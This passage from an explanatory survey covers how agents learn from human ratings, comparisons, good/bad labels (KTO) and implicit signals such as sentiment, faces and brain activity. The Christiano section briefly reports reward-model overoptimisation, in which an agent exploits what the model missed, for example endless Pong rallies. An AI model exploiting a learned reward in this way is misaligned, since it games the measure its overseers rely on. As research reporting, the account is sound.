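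Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, replaced that anchor with an assumption that more than half of the raters do better than chance. Their system takes a weighted vote and raises its trust in the raters who voted for the winning answer, with a larger increase when the result was clear. Across most simulated groups of 50 raters, it identified correct answers more accurately than a simple majority vote. The majority vote was slightly better when all the raters were equally reliable and not very good. In a grid task with five raters who were correct 70% of the time on average, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one rater.

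In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) combined such estimates with a rule that the agent requests votes after each run on the actions it is least sure about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, an agent giving insulin to a virtual adult kept blood glucose in the healthy range 60.6% of the time without ratings, 80.4% with votes on random actions and 88.6% with votes on uncertain ones. Erskine and colleagues also found that an agent told the true C did better than one that had to estimate it.

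All these raters were simulated, and their mistakes were independent. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again, so repeated votes from that person provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If most raters share a mistake, a system like MTIRL will also assign them higher trust scores because they agree with one another.

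### The same ratings, three different dogs

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as a replacement for the task's reward, and COACH and Advise as forms of guidance. The same ratings can lead to quite different results in the three methods. Suppose the trainer at the three-way fork gives mild approval when the dog first takes the long path, more when it finds the middle one, and full praise when it finds the short one, and then gradually stops praising the short path.

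In this example, TAMER starts with predictions of 0 and halves its prediction error after each rating. COACH starts with equal probabilities and uses α = 1 with no trace. Advise counts every positive rating as a "right" vote and uses C = 0.8, with one right path and no preference of its own.

| Path | Ratings, in order | TAMER: predicted rating | COACH: probability | Advise: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
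| Long | +0.2, five times | 0.19 | 14% | 79% |
| Middle | +0.6, twice | 0.45 | 17% | 1% |
| Short | +1, +1, +0.2, +0.2 | 0.34 | 69% | 20% |

TAMER now takes the middle path, COACH favours the short one and Advise favours the long one. None of the eleven ratings was negative.

After the second +1, TAMER predicted 0.75 for the short path. The two weaker ratings then pulled this below its prediction for the middle path. The mistake might not last long, because if the trainer rated the middle path −1, TAMER's prediction for it would fall to about −0.28 and the dog would return to the short path.

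Advise ranks the long path higher because it has five votes and the short path has four. An environment reward could correct this, but the agent's own experience would have to favour the short path by more than 4 to 1. Keeping the size of each rating would also help. The action-signalling learner of Ho and colleagues, which multiplies the odds by e^(2f), would give the short path a probability of about 87%.

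COACH gives the right answer here because the trainer's praise faded for the reason COACH is designed to handle. The last two ratings even raised the probability of the short path, from 64% to 69%. But if the short path had flooded after the dog's second walk, the trainer might have given +0.2 because that path had become worse than the middle one. The ratings would be identical, and TAMER's switch to the middle path would be correct.

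## Learning a reward model from ratings of whole stretches of behaviour

TAMER, COACH and Advise learn from ratings of single actions, and the rater usually watches the agent while it learns. That works for a few games of Tetris or a robot following a ball. But deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error, can take thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, which is more than anyone could rate. So in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge only a small sample of short recordings, and trained a reward model on those judgements to rate the rest.

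Each recording is a segment, and the pipeline repeats five steps:

1. Let the agent act, and record what it does.
2. Cut out some segments, often one or two seconds long.
3. Ask a person to rate each segment, or to say which of two is better.
4. Train the reward model to give every step a reward, so that the totals over the segments explain the person's judgements.
5. Train the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible, then go back to step 1.

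Unlike a TAMER agent, this agent adds up predicted rewards over time, which could bring back the loops that trapped far-sighted agents. Rating whole segments makes these loops easier to avoid. Suppose the rater gives a 2 to a clip in which the dog takes two steps towards the house, and a 0 to a clip in which it steps forward and then back, because it got nowhere. If the reward model gives every forward step one value and every backward step another, only +1 and −1 fit both ratings. A lap of pacing then adds up to zero, whereas it had a positive total in the earlier example, where each step was rated separately.

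The rater no longer has to indicate which step was good, because the reward model infers this from many segments. Longer segments make the inference harder but give the rater more context. In simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons with single frames than with clips. Longer clips were more useful each, but less useful per frame. People spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, while for longer clips the judging time rose roughly in proportion to length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length.

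### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two segments, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way. If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second, the probability that the person chooses the first is 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second, so an unexpected choice changes the reward model more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time,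 since they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

| Task | Human comparisons | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics, eight tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched agents trained on the environment reward |
| Atari, seven games | 5,500 per game | Improved substantially in most games, with mixed results against the environment reward |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
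| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward while standing on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time |

A comparison usually took three to five seconds. The researchers estimated the cost for an Atari game at about $36 of labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing. They had no reward function for the last three behaviours in the table, and supplied the comparisons themselves.

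People sometimes gave more useful guidance than the programmed reward did. In the driving game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so the game's own reward gives it little to learn from. Raters preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing one. In Q*bert, however, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

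People have to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of what mattered, and the agent exploited what the model had missed, a simple case of overoptimisation. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Christiano and colleagues also tested scores against comparisons using a simulated rater that made no mistakes. In the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on the exact total reward of each segment did much worse than one trained on comparisons. Human inconsistency cannot explain this, because the rater was simulated. The researchers thought the exact numbers were hard to predict because the sizes of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, neither method was consistently better. The robotics result is an argument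 against fitting raw numbers, but a system can use ratings without doing so.

### Sorting segments into classes

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the rater one segment at a time and ask for a class, such as "bad", "okay" or "good". The reward model adds up its predicted rewards for the segment, discounting later ones. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B₀, B₁, … divide this range into classes, and the probability that the rater puts a segment with rescaled return R in class i is

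Q(i) = e^(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ e^(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. The number k sets how sharply the probabilities fall off, and a low k suits an inconsistent rater. With five equally wide classes and k = 30, the formula gives:

| Predicted return | Very bad | Bad | Okay | Good | Very good |
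|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5% | 19% | 62% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 0.58 | 0.1% | 6% | 51% | 40% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 19% | 62% | 19% |

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the rater's answer. If the rater calls a segment "good", the loss is 1.68 at a predicted return of 0.50 and 0.48 at 0.70, so training raises the predicted return.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises this loss for ignoring the order of the classes, and adds a version that predicts the rating as a number. The criticism holds for this type of loss in general but is too strong here, because the class boundaries are ordered. For example, at a predicted return of 0.50, the loss is 5.3 for a rating of "very good", about three times the loss for "good".

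White and colleagues set the boundaries between classes according to how often the rater uses each rating. Suppose someone rates two segments "bad", five "okay" and three "good". The method sorts the ten predicted returns and puts one boundary halfway between the second and third lowest and the other halfway between the seventh and eighth. A strict rater who calls most segments "bad" therefore gets a wide "bad" class, and the method needs no fixed standard for what "bad" means.

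The best number of rating classes varied between tasks. With simulated ratings, a simulated walking robot did better with more classes, and five or six classes beat comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons and larger numbers did worse. White and colleagues suspect that the simulated rater's evenly spaced class boundaries suited the four-legged robot badly. One of them also rated a running robot using every number of classes from two to eight, with three training runs for each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. This fits the idea that two classes record too little information and that people struggle to use eight consistently, but the result comes from one expert and one task.

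### Training on ranks instead of boundaries

The loss that White and colleagues use pulls all the segments in a middle class towards the same predicted return, even if some are clearly better than others. R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, drops the boundaries and only tries to get the classes in the right order. For each set of segments it does the following:

1. Pick one segment at random from each class.
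2. Add up the discounted predicted rewards for each segment.
3. Rank the segments by these totals, with 0 for the lowest.
4. Take the difference between each segment's rank and its class number, square it, and average the results.

Suppose the model predicts totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 for segments rated "bad" (0), "okay" (1) and "good" (2). The totals' ranks, counting from 0 for the lowest, are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. To reduce it, the model must lower its prediction for the bad segment or raise it for the okay one.

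Ordinary ranks would give no direction for adjusting the model, because a small change in a total usually leaves every rank the same. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually with the totals. In this example they are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

Kharyal and colleagues proved that if the ratings contain no errors and the ranks are accurate enough, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it scores every segment above all the segments in lower classes. The rater's own reward function always meets this condition, whereas the earlier loss can rule it out. If ratings contain random errors, R4 learns to match the average rating a segment would get, so it can still learn the right order as long as better segments get higher ratings on average.

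In one test, the researchers moved some simulated ratings up or down by one class. R4 performed about as well with 80% of its ratings moved as the earlier method did with 10% moved.

They also compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three methods that use comparisons, giving each the same number of simulated judgements. The table shows the final environment return, averaged over five runs.

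| Task | R4 | Earlier rating method | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 did not significantly outperform the earlier rating method in the two four-legged tasks. Its lead over the best comparison method in the walking task is also doubtful, since the two methods did not differ significantly over training as a whole.

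The test also favours ratings because its simulated rater can use many classes without error. In the walking task, the rater began with 16 classes and later merged some of them, leaving 10. A choice among 16 classes can carry up to four bits of information, compared with one for a choice between two segments, but Yu and colleagues' raters could not use even 11 classes consistently. However, the test does not account for the extra viewing that comparisons require, since the rater has to watch two segments for each answer.

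The human study is therefore more informative about ratings in practice, though it did not include comparisons. The eight participants rated a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They could add a lower class for behaviour worse than any they had seen before, and skip segments they were unsure about. They used between six and seven classes on average. For each task, the researchers trained both rating methods on 100 of each person's ratings. For the hopping robot, R4 agents reached an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for the earlier method. For the arm, where returns are negative, the averages were −28 and −45.

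R4 could still run into trouble when people use the classes unevenly. It picks one segment from every class, so a segment that is alone in its class appears in every set, while a segment in a class of 40 appears in about one set in 40. A mistaken rating of a lone segment can therefore have a large effect. White and colleagues warn of a related problem for their own method, which can learn less well when most ratings fall in a few classes.

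### What each format shows about quality

Ratings and comparisons record different things about the same two segments:

| What the rater sees | Comparison | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two dreadful segments | One wins, or they tie | Both go in the lowest class |
| Two good segments, one slightly better | The better one wins | Both may go in the same class |
| One segment far better than the other | The same answer as for a slight difference | The classes are far apart |

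The comparison formula depends only on the difference between two totals. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as totals of 2 and 1, so comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward model's scale. This is harmless if every run has the same length. But if the agent's behaviour can end a run, adding a constant to the reward for every step can make the agent delay the ending or rush towards it. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks, because an ending can reveal whether the agent has done well. They also shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero.

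Ratings have an absolute meaning, but the two methods for learning from classes discard much of it. White and colleagues rescale the predicted returns to run from 0 to 1, and R4 uses only ranks. When segments have equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes neither loss. If nearly every segment was rated "bad", a designer can see that from the ratings, but the reward model learns mainly which segments were better than others.

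Ratings still have an advantage, because each one places a segment relative to all the others. If a rater calls 50 segments "good" and 50 "bad", those 100 ratings imply 2,500 comparisons between a good segment and a bad one. A hundred direct comparisons usually imply far fewer. But the ratings don't rank the 50 good segments against each other. Comparisons can, which makes them more useful as the agent improves. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and using comparisons later for fine-tuning.

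Twenty people also trained simulated robots using both ratings and comparisons, for 30 minutes each. They gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. Each comparison involved two clips, so people got through more clips when comparing, at about 17 per minute. But with only two rating classes, both kinds of answer carry at most one bit, so ratings could provide more information in the same time. The gap in answers per minute was widest for the running robot, where many pairs looked alike and a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

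Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt they did the task better when rating, but they liked both equally. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, people scored the workload of rating at an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they had no other format to compare it with.

These answers don't necessarily contradict Christiano and colleagues' view that comparing clips is easier than scoring them consistently, because sorting clips into "good" and "bad" is much simpler than giving each one a number.

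In White and colleagues' study, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. One participant's ratings produced a running robot that failed badly, while every other agent in that task ended with a positive return. Among the three most successful participants in each task, ratings clearly outperformed comparisons, but this is weak evidence because the researchers picked those participants after seeing the results. For backflips, which have no environment reward, the researchers themselves judged videos of the best agents and preferred the one trained on ratings.

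### Getting more from each judgement

A new reward model gives random rewards, so raters spend some of their early effort teaching it that random behaviour is bad. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) first train the reward model on 50,000 steps of random behaviour, all labelled with the lowest possible reward, before anyone gives ratings. The agent then learns briefly from the same data, so that the first segments people see differ from the random ones.

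Some of the labels are wrong because a random action is occasionally a good one. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small in their tasks. The bias would probably be larger in a task where random behaviour often succeeds.

They added this step to four comparison methods in nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. In three tasks with simulated numerical ratings, agents ended up about as good as those trained on the environment reward, in some cases after only 60 ratings. The step also helped when 16 people trained agents on two simple tasks, but those people gave comparisons, so the results for ratings come only from simulated raters.

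Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. The researchers had tested their methods on people other than themselves in fewer than half of the studies.

Low ratings can also guide the policy directly. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the segments from every rating class except the highest and adds a loss term that pushes the policy away from them, most strongly from those in the worst class. This would not work with pairwise comparisons, because the losing segment might still be good.

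People can also describe or demonstrate what they want. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten tasks:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and proposed combining the models in an ensemble. With error-free feedback, no single kind was best in every task. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In some tasks, every kind did much worse than the environment reward. Descriptions may have done well partly because the simulation could calculate the exact average reward of a group of situations, which a person would have to estimate.

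### Good and bad labels for language models

In language model training, a segment is usually a whole response to a user's prompt. People can label a single response as good or bad instead of comparing two. These labels are cheaper and quicker to collect because nobody has to produce and read a second response.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that learns from these labels without a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since training began:

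r = ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

The loss for one response is then

- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the label is "desirable"
- λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the label is "undesirable"

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the new model's own responses, and measures how far the model has moved overall. The method estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

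Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, z₀ is 5 and a response has an r of 15. Then σ(1) is 0.73, so the loss is 0.27 if the label is "desirable" and 0.73 if it is "undesirable". Training raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. A label has the most influence when r is close to z₀. When r is 50 above or below z₀, its influence is about 3% of the maximum. This helps reduce the effect of mislabelled responses on KTO training, but it can also reduce the effect of correct labels that are hard to learn from.

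In prospect theory, losses typically count about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. KTO weights desirable and undesirable responses equally by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when desirable responses had the same total weight or slightly more. They acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from money. The results therefore support the method much more than the psychological theory behind it.

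The main rival in their tests was direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains a language model without a separate reward model but needs comparisons. To create labels for KTO, the researchers split each comparison and marked the winner "desirable" and the loser "undesirable". In one set of tests, they trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with each method:

| Test score | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
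|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Questions in several languages (TydiQA) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

In the last column, KTO trained on only the winner or the loser of each comparison, so it had half as much data and no pairs. It still did much better than DPO in mathematics and reasoning. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable responses and gave the rest more weight, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

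Human judges also favoured KTO. They compared each model's responses with reference responses from an existing dataset, in 214 conversations per model. They preferred the KTO model's response to the reference 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1%.

But all of these labels came from comparisons, and those used for the table's results were synthetic. When two good responses are compared, the one that is not preferred gets labelled "undesirable", even though a person rating it alone might have approved. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive. It may have worsened KTO's results, but it also means that the experiments did not test labels from people who saw one response at a time. Such people might be inconsistent in ways that splitting comparisons does not reproduce.

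Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when responses are already labelled good or bad, especially if one label is much more common. For comparisons, they expect DPO to do better when people rarely make mistakes or contradict one another. If raters disagree about a response, KTO with equal weights tends to follow the majority, which the researchers note may be unfair to everyone else. For numerical ratings, they suggest choosing a cutoff between desirable and undesirable responses and giving more weight to extreme scores, much as Yu and colleagues' filter does.

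They also left open how to use such labels with models that do not assign an explicit probability to each response. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) takes up this problem for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one word at a time. It adopts KTO's separate labels because they suit feedback that is scarce or lopsided. Kharyal and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that go beyond two labels and train language models on ordered feedback.

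## When explicit assessments are available, and what is used when they are not

KTO can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and many chat assistants already have buttons for both, but it is hard to get people to press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They read the answers, knew what they wanted and could easily have rated them, but they had little reason to interrupt their work.

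### What a rating requires

An explicit assessment needs someone who sees the behaviour, live or in a recording, and can follow it at the speed it happens. That person must also understand the goal, have a way to answer and have a reason to bother. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a trainer who watches the agent and responds instantly to its decisions, which assumes all of this. Outside a laboratory, something is often missing:

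| Setting | Usually in place | Often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Home robot | An owner who knows what a tidy kitchen looks like | The owner, who may be out while the robot works |
| Factory robot | A worker standing next to it | A free hand and spare attention |
| Chat assistant | A user who reads the answer, and a button | A reason to press the button |
| Medical adviser | A patient who can say whether the advice was clear | The expertise to judge whether it was right |
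| Agent working alone for hours | Someone who sees the final result | Anyone who saw the steps |

A rating is usually still possible. An owner who comes home to find that the robot has cleared the table and broken a cup can rate the whole afternoon. But that one rating covers thousands of actions, so the robot has a hard credit assignment problem. The owner could watch a recording instead, but few people would be willing to watch one that long.

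Coroiu and colleagues point out that noise, lighting, time pressure and working procedures all limit how people can respond in a factory. A robot may not detect a spoken "good" beside a loud machine, and a worker using a touchscreen is not watching the robot. When an agent works alone for hours, nobody is there to judge each step, so designers often use automatic evaluators.

### Satisfied raters stop rating

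The chat-room agent Cobot had an audience for most of the day and a simple command for rating it, but a few people did much of the rating. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) report in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that, of the 254 people who rated Cobot, 218 gave 20 ratings or fewer and 15 gave at least 50. One person, called User M in the paper, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

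User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which people add their names to a statement, and Cobot learned to choose this kind of action for them with probability 0.99. As Cobot got better at pleasing User M, it received fewer ratings from them, and the same happened with another keen trainer. For most users, Cobot had too few ratings to learn a clear preference, so it chose almost evenly among its nine actions.

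The Tetris trainers described earlier stopped because they thought their agents could not improve any further. In both cases the ratings stopped while the agent was still acting, whereas a program that computes an environment reward would have kept producing rewards.

When people stop rating an agent, its mistakes can prompt them to start again, according to an earlier study cited in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015). A designer could therefore get more ratings by making the agent behave badly now and then. That might be acceptable for a cartoon dog but would be hard to justify for a factory robot.

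### Whether the people who answer are typical

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that users who press the thumbs buttons are self-selected and may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. It therefore advises against comparing rates in the rated conversations with rates in ordinary use, but treats trends over time within the rated conversations as informative.

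Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month, and 10% of them are bad. Users give a thumbs-up to 0.5% of the good answers and a thumbs-down to 5% of the bad ones.

| Month | Bad answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Second, same habits | 500 | 47.5 | 25 | 66% |
| Second, users praise half as often | 500 | 23.75 | 25 | 49% |

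The first month's 47% is badly misleading, because 90% of the answers were good. If users keep the same rating habits, the ratings correctly show an improvement in the second month. But if users get used to good answers and praise them half as often, the ratings hardly change even though the assistant makes half as many mistakes. Cobot's users changed their habits in roughly this way.

Keen raters can also skew an agent's behaviour towards their own preferences. To prevent this, Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. User M could have a large effect on Cobot's behaviour, but only while present. A single model trained on everyone's ratings lacks this protection unless its designers limit how much each person's ratings count.

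### Asking people to rate

One way to get more ratings is to ask for them. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed research on robots that learn from human feedback while working with people. They found 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and included the 20 that had real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Half of these studies had fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured how safe people felt.

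In a virtual-reality experiment, participants sorted coloured objects from crates while a humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the humanoid robot kept enough distance. One group could open the rating window at any time. For the other group, the window opened automatically for every third crate that the humanoid robot took to a conveyor belt.

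| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of ratings | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share positive | 93% | 78% |

These averages imply that unprompted raters gave fewer ratings overall but about twice as many thumbs-down, roughly 1.2 each compared with about 0.6 for prompted raters.

Unprompted ratings were also more strongly linked to how safe people later said they had felt. The estimated difference in strength was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% range from 0.13 to 1.9, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

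A likely reason is that people could complain as soon as the robot came too close, while a prompt might appear a minute later, when the robot was behaving well again. The design of the prompts may also have encouraged positive answers. They appeared as the robot completed a delivery, and the robots stopped automatically before any collision, so participants could reasonably say that the distance had been "sufficient".

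The researchers recruited participants at their own institute and excluded four people who never gave a rating. The results therefore provide little evidence about the people who give the fewest ratings, who are the ones prompts are meant to reach.

Prompting did not measurably increase mental workload, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. A system could leave the button available at all times and add occasional prompts to check on people who stay silent. It would have to analyse prompted and unprompted ratings separately, since a thumbs-up seems to mean less when prompted.

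### What silence can mean

When nobody rates an action, the learning algorithm can ignore that step or record a neutral 0. Knox and Stone used both methods at different times. Recording a 0 can do harm if the agent averages its ratings, because an action rated +1 once and then left unrated four times averages only 0.2, even if the rater was happy with it every time.

Loftin and colleagues proposed inferring what a rater's silence means from the rater's habits. If a dog trainer gives treats for correct moves and otherwise does nothing, silence means mild disapproval, while silence from a trainer who only scolds means mild approval.

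In their model, the rater first decides whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The rater then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right and μ₋ if it seemed wrong. This gives

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The agent divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the odds that the action was right by this ratio. The table shows this for four habits, with ε at 0.1 and the silence probabilities at 0.1 or 0.9. The last two columns show how many training sessions fitted each habit in the researchers' studies.

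| Rater's habit | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Effect of silence on the odds | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 10% | 10% | None | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly rewards | 18% | 82% | Divided by 4.6 | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly punishes | 82% | 18% | Multiplied by 4.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds | 90% | 90% | None | 3 | 10 |

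For comparison, explicit praise would multiply the odds by 9, so silence from a one-sided rater can be quite strong evidence.

People in these studies trained a virtual animal, robot or arrow to chase away objects that arrived from 12 points around the screen. Over half of the volunteers' sessions consisted mostly of rewards, compared with 11% of the paid workers' sessions. The researchers recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common, and volunteers with more dog-training experience were more likely to train this way. The paid workers could also earn a bonus if their agent learned well, which gave them a reason to give feedback every time. A system that assumed everyone gives feedback in the same way would have misread many of these people.

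In the first volunteer study, two algorithms took the average of the +1 and −1 ratings they received. One ignored silence and reached a perfect policy in 17% of sessions, while the other counted silence as 0 and did so in 19%. A third algorithm, which also ignored silence in this study, treated ratings as evidence about the right action and reached a perfect policy in 53% of sessions. Its lead therefore came from how it interpreted explicit ratings.

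The second volunteer study is the better test of silence. It compared that algorithm with a version that inferred during training whether each rater tended to stay silent after right actions or after wrong ones. The new version reached a perfect policy in significantly fewer steps. It was not clearly faster at getting half or three-quarters of the policy right, probably because it must be confident about some actions before it can infer the rater's tendency.

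This approach could fail when a satisfied rater leaves, because the model cannot represent the rater's absence. Suppose the agent has correctly learned that the rater mostly gives rewards, and it is 99% sure that an action is right. Each silence after the rater leaves divides the odds by 4.6, so after four silences the agent is only 19% sure. A camera or a "still there?" button could detect the absence so that the agent stops treating silence as feedback.

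### Reading faces and brain activity

People often react to an agent without meaning to rate it, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner or wincing when it heads for the stairs. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2020) tested whether an agent could learn from such implicit signals.

Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. They had a stake in the outcome because their pay depended on the taxi's earnings. A neural network then learned to predict these rewards from their head and face movements.

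The task was hard even for people. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three object types by reward. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and only one of the six did significantly better than chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings from the same 17 people that were not used in its training.

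An agent then learned from the live reactions of ten new people. In nine cases it earned more than an agent that acted at random, and in seven it came to favour a reward ranking that leads to the best behaviour. However, three types of object have only six possible rankings, so the agent had little to learn.

The network also worked on a robot that sorted rubbish. Its scores, averaged over 14 people, ranked eight recordings of the robot with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. This suggests that some facial reactions mean similar things in different tasks, in which case people would not have to train a new system for each task.

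The same smile can still show satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a reaction may come before or after the event that caused it. Participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to watch but the agent, but at home an owner might laugh at a message on their phone just as the robot drops a plate. The system could not detect whether a reaction was related to the agent, and Cui and colleagues warn that distracted users would affect its learning in unexpected ways.

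Brain activity can give a faster signal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that record it, usually with electrodes on the scalp. When someone makes or sees a mistake, the recording tends to show a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. This pattern, called an error-related potential, often appears before the person could have pressed a button.

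The signal is much harder to detect after a single event than in an average of many. One example from Poole and Lee averages 185 trials, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 14. An agent that has to learn from one mistake can't reduce noise this way.

Other brain activity overlaps with the error signal, including a response to rare or surprising events that peaks at about 300 milliseconds, so a surprisingly good move might look like an error. The signal may also reflect the person's own mistake, such as putting an object in the wrong crate. And because people have to be willing to wear electrodes, the method suits laboratories and medical devices better than home use.

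### Reading what users do next

Chat assistants have a more convenient source of feedback, because users often react to an answer in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each follow-up message from the Google developers. The model labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, together more than 13 times the share with explicit ratings.

The researchers checked a sample of 50 messages per category by hand. The labels matched human judgement for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If a quarter of all messages labelled neutral expressed an opinion, the method missed more than twice as many opinions as it found.

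Sentiment also differs from quality. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with code that contains a hidden bug. The system at first labelled many pasted error messages as negative, so the researchers had to add a step to separate them from the developer's own words. A third of the conversations had only one message from the user, which left nothing to analyse. Some of those users probably had what they needed, while others may have given up.

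Researchers find far more complaints when they define them more broadly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also counted rephrased requests, corrections and requests for more detail as negative feedback. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback of some kind. This share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because most of the conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples.

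The broader definition also makes detection harder. When a language model searched whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. A user may also ask for more detail out of new curiosity, even when the first answer had no fault.

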